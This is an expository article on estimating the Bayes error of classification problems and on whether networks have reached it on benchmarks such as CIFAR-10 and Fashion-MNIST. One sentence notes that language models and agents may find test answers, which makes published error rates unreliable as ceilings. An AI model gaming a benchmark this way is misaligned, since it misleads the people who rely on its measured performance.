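In a follow-up, *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, Koller and Reyes-González (2026) applied the transformer method to jets from W, Z and Higgs bosons. The gap was much smaller than for top quarks and almost disappeared in some cases. They suggest that these jets resemble ordinary jets more closely than top-quark jets do, which leaves less information for a classifier to miss. They acknowledge that the estimated optimum may depend on the generator.

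### Why success with few features does not carry over

*Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* names three sources of difficulty: ambiguous classes, a complicated boundary, and too few samples for the number of features. Ambiguity determines the Bayes error. The other two make the Bayes classifier hard to learn, and they were mild in the Gaussian experiments. Even in Ishida and colleagues' 20-feature problem, the Bayes classifier only adds up the features and checks whether the total is above 10.

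The artificial images of Theisen and colleagues also come from Gaussian classes. Someone who knew the map T could undo it and separate the classes with flat boundaries. The network receives only the images, so it must learn the relevant parts of the inverse map from examples.

Overlap alone does not predict the gap. On the artificial images, the gap grew as the classes overlapped more, but among the jets it was largest for top quarks, which are the easiest to distinguish from ordinary jets. The gap probably depends on how complicated the useful differences between the classes are and how many examples show them.

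A gap does not necessarily mean that the network is poor, either. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the lowest error any learner can expect from a finite sample in a simplified problem. For large problems, this minimum depends on the ratio of training cases to features. The error of a network trained on 60,000 images may therefore be close to the lowest that any method could achieve with those images and still be well above the Bayes error.

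A classifier that reaches the limit on artificial data can still do badly on other data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the artificial data gradually move away from the real data. At one intermediate distance, the best training runs reached the Bayes error on real data, while the worst did no better than chance. In a deliberately extreme test, the training set also included real cases with inverted labels. The classifier came within 0.17 percentage points of the Bayes error on the artificial data and within 0.16 points of the worst-case error on the real data.

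## How can the limit be estimated from labelled samples?

On real data nobody knows the true densities, so the Bayes error must be estimated from labelled cases. Any classifier's error rate is an upper bound on it. A lower bound is harder to get, because it requires evidence that no classifier can have a lower error rate than that bound. Most methods measure how often similar cases have different labels. In simulations with only a few features, the best of these methods needed 1,000 to 2,500 cases per class to come within a few percentage points of the true value.

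### What a classifier's error rate shows

No classifier can beat the Bayes classifier, so the Bayes error R* lies between 0 and the true error rate E of any classifier, as Ushio and colleagues note. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 2,000 new cases. Its measured error rate is 5% with a standard error of about 0.5 points, so its true error rate is below about 5.8% with 95% confidence, and so is R*. But a high error rate does not rule out a low R*.

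This ceiling can be too low if many classifiers are tested on the same test set. If 100 classifiers each have a true error rate of 5% and make their errors independently, the luckiest will have a measured error rate of about 3.8%. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) says that the best published error rate is a valid ceiling only if the models have not overfitted the test set, and considers this increasingly hard to assume for language models and for agents, which may find the test answers. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* mentions recent work that uses an estimate of the best possible performance to detect contaminated data, since a score well above the limit is suspicious.

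### Why no method works for every distribution

Two populations can have very different Bayes errors and still produce samples that look the same. In an earlier example, one coin toss for each value of x permanently set its class, so R* was zero. If a fresh coin toss set the label of every case instead, R* would be 50%. A sample can reveal the difference only if the same value occurs more than once. With a billion equally likely values and a sample of 1,000 cases, the chance of a repeat is about 1 in 2,000, so any method gives practically the same estimates for both populations. For at least one of them, those estimates must be wrong by an average of about 25 percentage points or more.

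A much larger sample would contain repeats and settle the question for these two populations. But Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, prove that no estimator converges at a guaranteed rate for all distributions. For any sequence of estimators, one for each sample size n, and any sequence of positive numbers a_n that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the expected error of the estimate is at least a_n at infinitely many sample sizes. This holds even with only two classes and a single feature that takes whole-number values.

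An estimate can still converge to R* despite the theorem. Devroye and colleagues credit Stone with showing in 1977 that universally consistent learning methods exist. Training such a method on half of the cases and measuring its error rate on the other half gives an estimate that converges to R* as the sample grows. But without further knowledge of the distribution, nobody can say how close the estimate is at a given sample size.

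Assumptions about smoothness make rates possible again. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, whose method for protecting photographs raises the Bayes error, estimate the posterior at each case by averaging the labels of similar cases. In one example with a known Bayes error of 14.27%, this gave 14.26%. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) they bound the error of the estimate by an expression of the form

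Aσ² + B/√(nσ^D)

where σ is the width of the neighbourhood, D is the number of features, and A and B are constants. A wide neighbourhood includes cases with different posteriors, which the first term covers, and a narrow one contains few cases, which the second term covers. The best compromise makes the bound shrink like n^(−2/(D+4)). Halving it takes 8 times as many cases with two features and 128 times as many with ten. This doesn't contradict Antos and colleagues, because no single pair of constants works for all distributions.

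### Nearest neighbours

In a very large sample, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar known case, amounts to probability matching. As shown earlier, it is then wrong with probability 2η(1 − η) at each x. If r is the smaller of η and 1 − η, the classifier's error rate approaches

R_NN = E[2r(1 − r)]

Since r is at most ½, 2r(1 − r) is at least r, so R_NN is at least the average of r, which is R*. The average of r² is also at least the square of the average of r, so R_NN is at most 2R* − 2R*². These are Cover and Hart's bounds:

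R* ≤ R_NN ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

Solving the right-hand inequality for R* gives the floor that an ordinary error rate can't provide:

½(1 − √(1 − 2R_NN)) ≤ R* ≤ R_NN

If R_NN is 20%, the Bayes error is between 11.3% and 20%. Both extremes can occur. The two overlapping uniform densities from the earlier example have an R_NN of 20% and a Bayes error of 20%, because every case is either certain or a coin toss. Two perfectly separate classes in which 11.3% of labels are flipped at random also have an R_NN of 20%, but their Bayes error is 11.3%. For the table of 1,000 cases, R_NN is 28.6%, which puts R* between 17.3% and 28.6%, and the true value is 20%.

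With C classes, the lower bound on the Bayes error is R_NN / (1 + √(1 − C·R_NN/(C − 1))), where R_NN is the large-sample error rate of the nearest-neighbour classifier. For ten classes and an R_NN of 20%, the bound is 10.6%.

Voting among k neighbours narrows the range. Devroye (1981), in *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination*, proves that for odd k of at least 5, the error rate in a very large sample is at most (1 + a_k)R*, where

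a_k = (0.34√k / (k − 3.25)) × (1 + 0.97/√(k − 3))

The limiting error rate of a vote among nearest neighbours is at most 1.73 times the Bayes error with 5 neighbours, 1.09 times with 25 and 1.04 times with 101. If a vote among 25 neighbours had a limiting error rate of 10%, the Bayes error would be at least 9.1%.

These floors assume an unlimited sample. In a finite sample, the neighbours are some distance away and may have different posteriors, which usually raises the error rate, so the calculated floor can exceed the true Bayes error. The problem gets worse with more features. If cases are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube containing 1% of them spans 10% of each feature's range when there are two features, but 63% when there are ten.

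Another method estimates the posterior directly from the neighbours' labels. If 3 of a case's 10 nearest neighbours belong to class 1, the estimated posterior of class 1 is 0.3. The estimated chance of error is the smaller of the two classes' shares, here also 0.3, and the method averages it over all cases. When k, the number of neighbours, is small, the estimate is too low because the method treats majorities that arise by chance as real. For example, where the true posterior is ½, the chance of error is 50%, but the smaller share averages 31% among 5 neighbours and 46% among 101. A large k brings in distant cases, which tends to make the estimate too high. The right k depends on the unknown distribution.

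The estimate also depends on whether a case's own label is counted when predicting that label. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that does the calculation both ways. Including the case's own label gives an optimistic figure, used as the lower estimate, and leaving it out gives the upper estimate.

Dai and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour estimates on artificial texts whose Bayes error is known exactly. Their program draws a set of factors that fully determine the outcome, then writes a short memo that mentions only some of them. Adding up the probabilities of the unmentioned factors gives the exact posterior. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, and the true probability that it will default within a year is 12.3%. In two of the three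 subjects, peer review and credit risk, the estimates often remained above the true Bayes error even with 4,000 cases.

### Bounds from divergences and entropy

A divergence measures how different two distributions are. The total variation distance gives R* exactly, but many other divergences are easier to calculate or estimate, although they give only bounds on R*.

The Bhattacharyya bound uses the fact that the smaller of two positive numbers is never larger than the square root of their product. Applied to the scaled curves, this gives

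R* ≤ √(π_1π_2) ∫ √(p(x|1) p(x|2)) dx

The Chernoff bound generalises the Bhattacharyya bound by replacing √(ab) with a^s b^(1−s) and choosing the s between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest bound. For Gaussians with equal spread and means d standard deviations apart, the integral becomes e^(−s(1−s)d²/2). If d is 2 and the classes are equally common, the best s is ½, so both bounds are ½e^(−½), or 30.3%. If the priors are 0.7 and 0.3, the best s is 0.29, which lowers the bound from 27.8% to 25.4%. The exact Bayes errors in these examples are 15.9% and 13.9%.

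Entropy measures the uncertainty about the class in bits. Where the posterior is η, it is

h(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

The binary entropy h(η) is 1 bit at η = ½ and zero when the class is certain. If H is the average of h(η) over all cases, R* is at most H/2. By Fano's inequality, h(R*) is at least H, which gives a lower bound on R*.

The Henze–Penrose divergence compares the classes through the density of all cases, p(x):

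D = 1 − ∫ p(x|1) p(x|2) / p(x) dx

The divergence D is 0 for identical classes and 1 for classes that do not overlap. By Bayes' formula, 2π_1π_2(1 − D) equals E[2η(1 − η)], the limiting error rate of the nearest-neighbour classifier. So the bounds on R* from D are the same as Cover and Hart's.

For two equally common Gaussians with d = 2, the results are:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
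| Bhattacharyya | 10.2% | 30.3% |
| Entropy | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| Henze–Penrose, or nearest neighbour | 12.9% | 22.5% |
| Exact Bayes error | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The upper bounds have the same order in every two-class problem, because at every x

min(η, 1 − η) ≤ 2η(1 − η) ≤ ½h(η) ≤ √(η(1 − η))

Another advantage of the Henze–Penrose bound is that it can be estimated from a simple graph, without any densities. A minimum spanning tree joins all the cases with lines so that a path connects any two of them and the total length is as small as possible. As the sample grows, the share of lines that join cases from different classes approaches 2π_1π_2(1 − D). If 450 of a tree's roughly 2,000 lines join different classes, the estimate of R_NN is 22.5%, which puts R* between about 12.9% and 22.5%. A nearest-neighbour classifier does much the same by comparing each case with its closest neighbour, and Renggli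 and colleagues expect it to give a slightly lower error rate than the tree.

The Bhattacharyya and Chernoff bounds require the densities. Engineers often fit a Gaussian to each class and use the Gaussian formula, but the result is a valid bound only if the classes are close to Gaussian. *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* shows that, for two equally common classes with the same variance and means d standard deviations apart, some pair of distributions has a Bayes error of at least 2/(4 + d²). With d = 4, that is 10%, which is above the 6.8% Bhattacharyya bound given by the Gaussian formula. Two Gaussians with the same separation have a Bayes error of 2.3%.

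An example with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 reaches this 10%. In both classes, 20% of cases have the value 2. The other 80% have the value −0.5 in class 1 and 4.5 in class 2. The classes overlap only at 2, where any guess is right half the time, so the Bayes error is 10%. The supposed ceiling of 6.8% is therefore too low. If only the means are known, the Bayes error of two equally common classes can be arbitrarily close to 50%.

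### Kernel density estimates

The kernel density estimates described earlier make no such assumption about shape. Here the bump around each training case extends over all features jointly, whereas naive Bayes used a separate density estimate for each feature. Bayes' formula then turns the estimated densities into posteriors, and averaging the chance of error over the cases gives an estimate of R*.

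The width of the bumps is hard to choose. If they are very narrow, each case lies under its own bump and hardly any other, so the classes seem not to overlap. Wide bumps make the classes seem to overlap more than they do. For example, if the true classes are round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and d = 2, bumps of width b raise the standard deviation of the estimated clouds to √(1 + b²) on average. This reduces the separation from 2 to 2/√(1 + b²). With D features and 1,000 cases per class, a common rule sets b to 1,000^(−1/(D+4)).

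| Features D | Width b | Overlap of the blurred classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.6% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 19.7% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 21.2% |

The true Bayes error is 15.9% in all three cases. Random gaps between the bumps add a second error, which can shift the estimate in the opposite direction.

### BOLT, a training loss built on an upper bound

Methods based on neighbours or densities do not need a trained classifier. *BOLT* starts from a classifier's outputs instead. For two classes, let g(x) be a network's output, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the network favours class 2. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues prove with a variational formula for divergences that, for any such g,

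R* ≤ π_1 E_1[g(x)] + π_2 E_2[1 − g(x)]

where E_1 and E_2 are averages over the members of each class. There is also a simpler reason. The right-hand side is the error rate of a classifier that answers class 2 with probability g(x), and no classifier, random or not, can have an error rate below R*. The bound is therefore as safe as the ceiling from an ordinary classifier, provided that engineers calculate it on new cases, and it gives no floor.

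The bound is more useful as a training loss because it changes smoothly with the network's weights. The number of errors changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. For each case, the loss is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. The average loss is lowest when g is 0 wherever class 1 is more likely and 1 wherever class 2 is more likely. In the table of 1,000 cases, g is then 0 for low readings and 1 for the others, and the average loss is 0.200, exactly the Bayes error. With two classes, the loss is half the hinge loss applied to a score between −1 and 1, so minimising it does not recover the posteriors either.

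With more than two classes, the lowest possible loss can exceed R*, because the loss compares each class with the sum of the scaled curves of all earlier classes, whereas the Bayes classifier compares it with the tallest one. Suppose the first, second and third classes have posteriors of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 at some x. The second posterior is larger than the first, but the third is smaller than their sum of 0.60, so the best network picks the second class and is wrong 65% of the time instead of 60%. If the third class came first in the order, the network would pick it, as the Bayes classifier does. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues prove that the excess is smaller than R* whenever R* is above zero. With a Bayes error of 5%, the lowest loss is therefore below 10%.

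They compared the loss with cross-entropy on five real datasets, using the same networks for both and averaging five runs.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | BOLT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| MNIST (digits) | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.9% | 91.3% |

The gains are consistent, but they do not show how close either network is to the limit. That can be measured on artificial data for which the Bayes error is known. One test used four equally common classes with 20 features, each class a Gaussian distribution with the same centre but a different standard deviation (1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5). The best rule depends only on the distance from the centre, and its exact error rate is 26.5%. With 25,600 training cases, the network had an error rate of 28.5% with the new loss and 29.9%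 with cross-entropy. With the same number of cases, a direct estimate of the Bayes error, made by comparing the numbers of cases from each class in small balls, was 28.1%, which is 1.6 points too high.

### A comparison on simulated data

Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) compared three families of estimators, based on nearest neighbours, the Henze–Penrose divergence and kernel densities. They tested these on two-class problems with four types of distribution, including some with curved boundaries and classes with several peaks. Many earlier tests had used simple Gaussian classes, on which almost any method can do well with suitable settings. Each scenario had 2,500 simulations covering a wide range of Bayes errors, and the true values came from the 1,024,000 random draws described earlier.

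They wanted to know how far off an estimate from a single sample might be, since an engineer has only one sample. They recorded the range that contained 95% of the deviations from the true Bayes error, and considered an estimator useful if this range was less than 5 percentage points wide.

The nearest-neighbour method was the most accurate overall, but it needed at least 1,000 cases per class to meet the target, and 2,500 with only four features. With more features, other estimators were more accurate than nearest neighbours, but they did not meet the target either.

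Part of this uncertainty is sampling error, which no method can avoid. With 1,000 cases per class, even the true Bayes classifier's measured error rate can be off by about 2 percentage points, so the target is demanding when the Bayes error is high. When the Bayes error is 5%, the measured rate can be off by only about 1 point.

A range of 5 points may be enough to decide whether a project is feasible. If a factory needs 95% accuracy and the estimated limit is 80%, a better classifier will not reach the target. But a 5-point range is too wide to show whether a classifier with a 12% error rate can still improve when the estimated Bayes error is 10%. The requirement of 2,500 cases per class is also for data with only four features, and an image has far more.

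### Checking estimators with added label noise

Simulated data may be easier or harder than real data, but the true Bayes error of real data is unknown, so there is nothing to compare an estimate with. Renggli and colleagues' framework, FeeBee, adds a known amount of label noise to a real dataset. They do not know the Bayes error before or after adding the noise, but they know how the two values are related and can check estimates against that relationship.

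With two classes, suppose we flip each label with probability ν, which is at most ½. A case then has the label "class 1" if it had that label and we did not flip it, or if it had the other label and we did. The new posterior is

(1 − ν)η + ν(1 − η) = ν + (1 − 2ν)η

The posterior of class 2 changes in the same way, so the less likely class stays the less likely one and its probability r becomes ν + (1 − 2ν)r. Averaging over all cases gives

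R*_ν = ν + (1 − 2ν)R*

When ν is 0.1, a Bayes error of 5% rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. When ν is 0.5, the labels are random, so the Bayes error is 50% whatever it was before.

FeeBee works with any number of classes C. With probability ρ, it replaces each label with one drawn at random from all C classes, including the original. The Bayes error then becomes (1 − ρ)R* + ρ(1 − 1/C). With two classes, this is the same formula with ν = ρ/2.

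The test also needs s, the best error rate anyone has achieved on the original data. The Bayes error of that data is between 0 and s. If s is 5%, the Bayes error must be between 10% and 14% after flipping 10% of the labels, and between 40% and 41% after flipping 40%. An estimate outside the allowed range is certainly wrong. Renggli and colleagues repeat the calculation at 11 noise levels and add up how far the estimates fall outside their ranges. They scale the total so that 0 means no estimate fell outside its range and 1 is the score of random guessing.

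They applied the test to six datasets of images and texts. Raw pixels worked badly for every method, so they first passed the images and texts through various transformations, including networks that had already been trained on other data. These are the best scores on CIFAR-10:

| Estimator | Score for lower bound | Score for upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among several neighbours | 0.03 | 0.15 |
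| Single nearest neighbour | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Henze–Penrose spanning tree | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Class shares among neighbours | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Kernel density | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Methods based on a vote among neighbours gave the best lower bounds on every dataset, though on some they tied with the single nearest neighbour. No single method was best for upper bounds. But Renggli and colleagues had used the score itself to choose the transformation and settings for each method. An engineer with one dataset might instead choose the ones that give the lowest estimate on the original labels. That worked almost as well for the single nearest neighbour and the spanning tree, but much worse for most of the other methods. For example, it raised the lower-bound score by 0.64 for kernel densities on CIFAR-10.

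Since a transformation may discard information, even an accurate estimate for the transformed features can be too high for the original images.

The label-noise test can show that an estimator is badly wrong or does not respond correctly to a known change in the Bayes error. It cannot determine the original Bayes error or detect mistakes inside the allowed range. That range is narrow for CIFAR-10, where the best error rate at the time was 0.5%. For a set of Yelp reviews with five classes, the best error rate was 27.8%, so any estimate of the original Bayes error from 0 to 27.8% passes. The vote among neighbours scored a perfect 0.00 for its lower bound on the Yelp reviews, although its estimates clearly did not follow the rising noise. If the model with the best error rate overfitted the test set, the allowed range may exclude the true value.

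The kind of noise also matters. Replacing labels at random produces what Wheat and colleagues call noisy labels, whereas real classes may mix mainly along their border. If the original classes hardly overlap, random replacement makes all cases about equally uncertain. The floor calculated from R_NN equals the Bayes error when all cases are equally uncertain, so the test favours that method. On the two uniform densities, where all the uncertainty is in the overlap, the same formula gives 11.3% instead of the true 20%.

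## Have classifiers reached the limit on real datasets?

On some image benchmarks, the best networks have error rates below the estimated Bayes error. Either something lowered the networks' measured error rates or the estimates are too high for the labels in use. On CIFAR-10, the best-studied case, the estimates are too high. The published estimates are therefore not accurate enough to show that a network has reached the limit for a benchmark's original labels.

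### Estimating the limit from soft labels

Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error from soft labels alone. Since R* is the average of min(η, 1 − η) when there are two classes, anyone who has the true posteriors c_1 to c_n of n randomly chosen cases can estimate it as

(1/n) Σ_i min(c_i, 1 − c_i)

For example, soft labels of 0.95, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.05 give error probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.05, so the estimate is their average, 17.5%.

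The calculation needs no images and no trained model. A hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated confidence in each diagnosis without storing any patient's data. With 10,000 exact soft labels, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error, however many features each case has.

Soft labels for the members of one class are enough if the prior of that class is known. With E_1 for the average over the members of class 1, Ishida and colleagues show that

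R* = π_1 (1 − E_1[max(0, 2 − 1/c)])

In the table of 1,000 cases, 72.7% of class A have a low reading. For that reading, c is 0.889 and the expression in square brackets is 0.875. The expression is zero for the other readings, so the result is 0.55 × (1 − 0.727 × 0.875), or 20%, as before.

### The bias from having few annotators

In practice nobody knows the exact posteriors, so researchers usually substitute the share of annotators who chose each class. Each share is right on average, but the smaller of the two, which estimates the chance of error, is too low on average. The same bias occurs when the shares come from a few nearest neighbours. The table gives the average estimate for cases that all have the same true chance of error.

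| True chance of error | 1 annotator | 3 annotators | 10 annotators | 50 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 21.0% | 28.8% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 25.0% | 37.7% | 44.4% |

With 50 annotators, the bias is noticeable only where opinion is almost evenly split. Ushio and colleagues prove that, for a case with posterior η and m annotators, the estimate is too low by at most

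η(1 − η) / (m|2η − 1|)

and never by more than √(π/(2m)). Halving the bound takes twice as many annotators when η is far from one half, but four times as many when it is very close.

If Ishida and colleagues know which class is more likely for each case, they can remove the bias by averaging the share of annotators who chose the other class. This works even with one annotator per case, but it amounts to measuring the error rate of the Bayes classifier, and that classifier is usually unknown.

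### CIFAR-10: a network below the estimate

CIFAR-10H contains labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four different ways, estimated the Bayes error of each two-class problem from the human labels, and compared it with the error rates of four networks. The most accurate network, a Vision Transformer pretrained on other images, had an error rate below the estimated Bayes error in all four problems.

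For the split between animals and vehicles, Ushio and colleagues give the network's error rate as 0.05%, or 5 errors in 10,000 images. The human labels put the Bayes error of this split at 0.50%, which would mean about 50 errors with a standard deviation of 7. Chance cannot explain such a large difference. (Ishida and colleagues' list of classes puts birds with the vehicles, so the two figures may refer to slightly different splits, but the network was below the estimate in the other problems too.)

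Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had overfitted the test set. About 3% of the CIFAR-10 test images have duplicates or near-duplicates among the training images. They repeated the test on ciFAIR-10, which replaces those test images, and on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs chosen to resemble the original ones. The network's error rate rose slightly on ciFAIR-10 and much more on CIFAR-10.1, but it stayed below the estimate on both.

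Their explanation is that the two sets of labels are based on different information. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the web for the name of each class, shrank the photographs they found to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove the wrongly labelled ones. The original labels therefore come from the full-size photographs. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes. If 70% of them call a brown blur a horse and 30% call it a truck, that image adds 30 percentage points to the sum used to compute the estimate. But the photograph has a single original label, and a network may be able to predict it from details that people miss.

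To make the networks' error rates comparable with the estimated Bayes error, Ishida and colleagues scored the networks against labels drawn at random from the annotators' choices. The Vision Transformer's error rate on these labels was equal to the estimate or slightly above it, and they concluded that the network had reached or nearly reached the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H.

The network's error could fall below the estimate in this comparison only by chance. If a share c of annotators chose class 1 for an image, the network's answer is wrong for either c or 1 − c of the drawn labels, and the estimate always uses the smaller share. A gap therefore appears only where the network disagrees with the majority of annotators. The small gap is still good evidence that the network is close to the limit for predicting what one of these annotators would choose. But the Bayes error for the original labels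 is a different quantity. Five errors in 10,000 images put it below about 0.11% with 95% confidence, if the test set is sound, and the human labels do not show how far below.

Having too few annotators cannot explain the discrepancy, because it makes the estimate too low. For 10,000 images with 50 annotators each, Ushio and colleagues report that their formula gives an upper limit of 0.00276 on this bias, over 200 times smaller than the 0.557 from Ishida and colleagues' formula.

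Both numbers need a correction. Ushio and colleagues leave out a factor of 2 in the older formula, which should give 0.415. That is still too loose to be useful, since a two-class Bayes error is at most 0.5. For the new formula, they assume that the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, the network's error rate on the original labels. If that were true, the bias could not exceed 0.0005 either, because the estimate is never negative. The annotators' labels also have a higher Bayes error than the original ones. With a ceiling of 0.005 on the Bayes error, the new formula allows a bias of about 0.0095, which is more than the ceiling. With 50 annotators, the formula gives a tighter bound than the ceiling only when the ceiling is above about 0.025.

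### Fashion-MNIST and more than two classes

Ishida and colleagues also collected several human labels for each Fashion-MNIST test image. They put T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts in one class and the remaining five categories, such as trousers and bags, in the other. They estimated the Bayes error at 3.48%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.08 percentage points. ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, was wrong on 3.85% of labels drawn from the annotators' choices.

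The gap of 0.37 points again comes entirely from images where the network disagreed with the majority. If annotators split 90 to 10 on each of those images, about 47 of the 10,000 would account for the gap. Ishida and colleagues suggest that a better-suited network, more careful tuning or training on altered copies of the images might close it.

*Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2023) extends the estimator to any number of classes by averaging one minus the largest share. It also merges the ten categories into three classes.

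| Human labels | 2 classes | 3 classes | 10 classes | Best network on the original 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.50% | 1.77% | 4.56% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 3.48% | 9.32% | 28.25% | 3.09% |

The estimates rise with the number of classes because there are more ways to be wrong. Mistaking a shirt for a coat counts as an error with ten classes but not with two.

With ten classes, both estimates are about nine times the best network's error rate. Jeong and colleagues suggest that networks may have overfitted the test sets and that non-expert annotators may have made many mistakes. Overfitting would have to be enormous to explain the Fashion-MNIST results, where a classifier at the supposed limit would make 2,825 errors on 10,000 images and the best network made 309. Ishida and colleagues' explanation for CIFAR-10 fits better, because the Fashion-MNIST images are grey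 and only 28 by 28 pixels, while the photographs they were made from are much clearer.

### Correcting the soft labels

Ushio and colleagues tried to correct human soft labels using the original labels. They assume that each case has a soft label, which may be distorted, and one original label drawn from the true posterior. They can then use the original labels to calibrate the soft labels, so that, for example, 70% of the cases with a soft label of 0.7 belong to class 1.

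Soft labels can be perfectly calibrated and still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes that do not overlap, so the Bayes error is zero. Giving every case a soft label of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all cases belong to class 1, but the estimated Bayes error is then 50%.

The estimate is too high because perfectly calibrated soft labels give the Bayes error of a problem in which the soft label is the only feature. If the soft label depends only on x, this error cannot be lower than R*, but it can be much higher if the soft label discards information about the class. Calibrated soft labels therefore give an upper bound on R*, and estimating R* itself requires further assumptions.

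Ushio and colleagues propose isotonic calibration, which has three steps:

1. Sort the cases by their soft labels, from lowest to highest.
2. Replace the soft labels with the sequence of numbers that never decreases and has the smallest squared distance from the ordinary labels of 0 and 1.
3. Average the smaller of each new number and one minus that number.

Suppose five cases have soft labels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and ordinary labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third ordinary labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. The new soft labels are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the estimated Bayes error is 20%.

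This estimate converges to R* if the original soft labels rank the cases in the same order as the true posteriors. Annotators may be far too cautious or far too confident, as long as they are more confident about the clearer cases. Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3) for n cases. If each soft label is the share of m annotators who chose a class, chance can change the order, and the bound on the error then includes an extra term proportional to 1/√m, which adding cases does not remove.

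The isotonic estimate can be calculated more simply, as the lowest error rate that any single cut on the soft labels achieves on the ordinary labels. In the example, a cut between 0.4 and 0.6 gets one of the five cases wrong. If the soft labels rank the cases correctly, the Bayes classifier is itself such a cut, so the method works. The estimate converges faster than the theorem guarantees, because the sampling errors of all possible cuts shrink together like 1/√n. If annotators rank some cases wrongly, even the best cut may make more errors than the Bayes classifier, and the estimate then stays too high however many cases there are.

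On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, calibration brought the estimates much closer to the networks' error rates on the original labels, but the results depended on the method. Histogram binning, which sorts soft labels into groups and averages the ordinary labels within each, gave an estimate well above the network's error rate on Fashion-MNIST when it used 25 groups. In the FeeBee test with added label noise, isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best methods on most datasets. Even a good isotonic estimate is the error rate of a simple classifier built from human opinions, so a network that matches it may still be far from the limit.

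### Peer review and film ratings

The soft-label method also works when nobody can list the features. Ishida and colleagues applied it to acceptance decisions at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They averaged the reviewers' scores for each paper, weighted by the reviewers' stated confidence, and used the final decisions to convert the averages into probabilities of acceptance. The estimated Bayes error rose from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022, then fell to 8.0% in 2023. Ushio and colleagues later repeated the analysis on 32,829 submissions from 2017 to 2025, using several calibration methods.

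They describe the Bayes error here as the probability that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. The data do not support that interpretation, because the labels are the conference's decisions and quality was not measured separately. If the organisers accepted exactly the papers with an average score above 6, the Bayes error would be zero even if the reviewers had chosen their scores at random. An estimate of 8% means only that someone who knows a paper's average score can predict about 92% of decisions, and someone who has also read the reviews might do better.

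Jeong and colleagues estimated the Bayes error of predicting whether a viewer will like a film, using ratings from MovieLens, a collection of 25 million ratings by 162,000 people. They rescaled the ratings from 0.5–5 to 0–1 and treated the results as probabilities of liking the film, which gave an estimate of about 31%. But a rating is not a probability. If every viewer rates a film 3, its value is 0.56, which implies a 44% chance of error even though the viewers agree completely.

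### Estimates from normalizing flows

Theisen and colleagues estimated the Bayes errors of 11 image datasets without using human soft labels. They trained a normalizing flow on each dataset, took the exact Bayes error of its generated images as an estimate for the real ones, and compared it with the best error rates published by 2021. These are eight of the results:

| Dataset | Estimate from the flow | Best network |
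|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.80% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits, 47 balanced classes) | 9.47% | 8.95% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits, 62 classes) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

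On six of the 11 datasets, the best network had a lower error rate than the supposed minimum. Some of the differences are small. On Fashion-MNIST, the network's error rate was only about 1.5 standard errors below the estimate. But on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a classifier at the estimated limit would make about 246 errors, and the best network made 30.

Theisen and colleagues warn that the estimates may be wrong if a flow does not fit the real images well. They measured the fit by the probability density that each flow assigned to unseen images. The fit was poor for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, probably because there were too few training images. They also acknowledge having no obvious way to check how close a flow's Bayes error is to that of the real images.

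The estimates are more useful for comparing datasets. Among the six datasets that the flows fitted best, the order of the estimates matched the order of the best networks' error rates.

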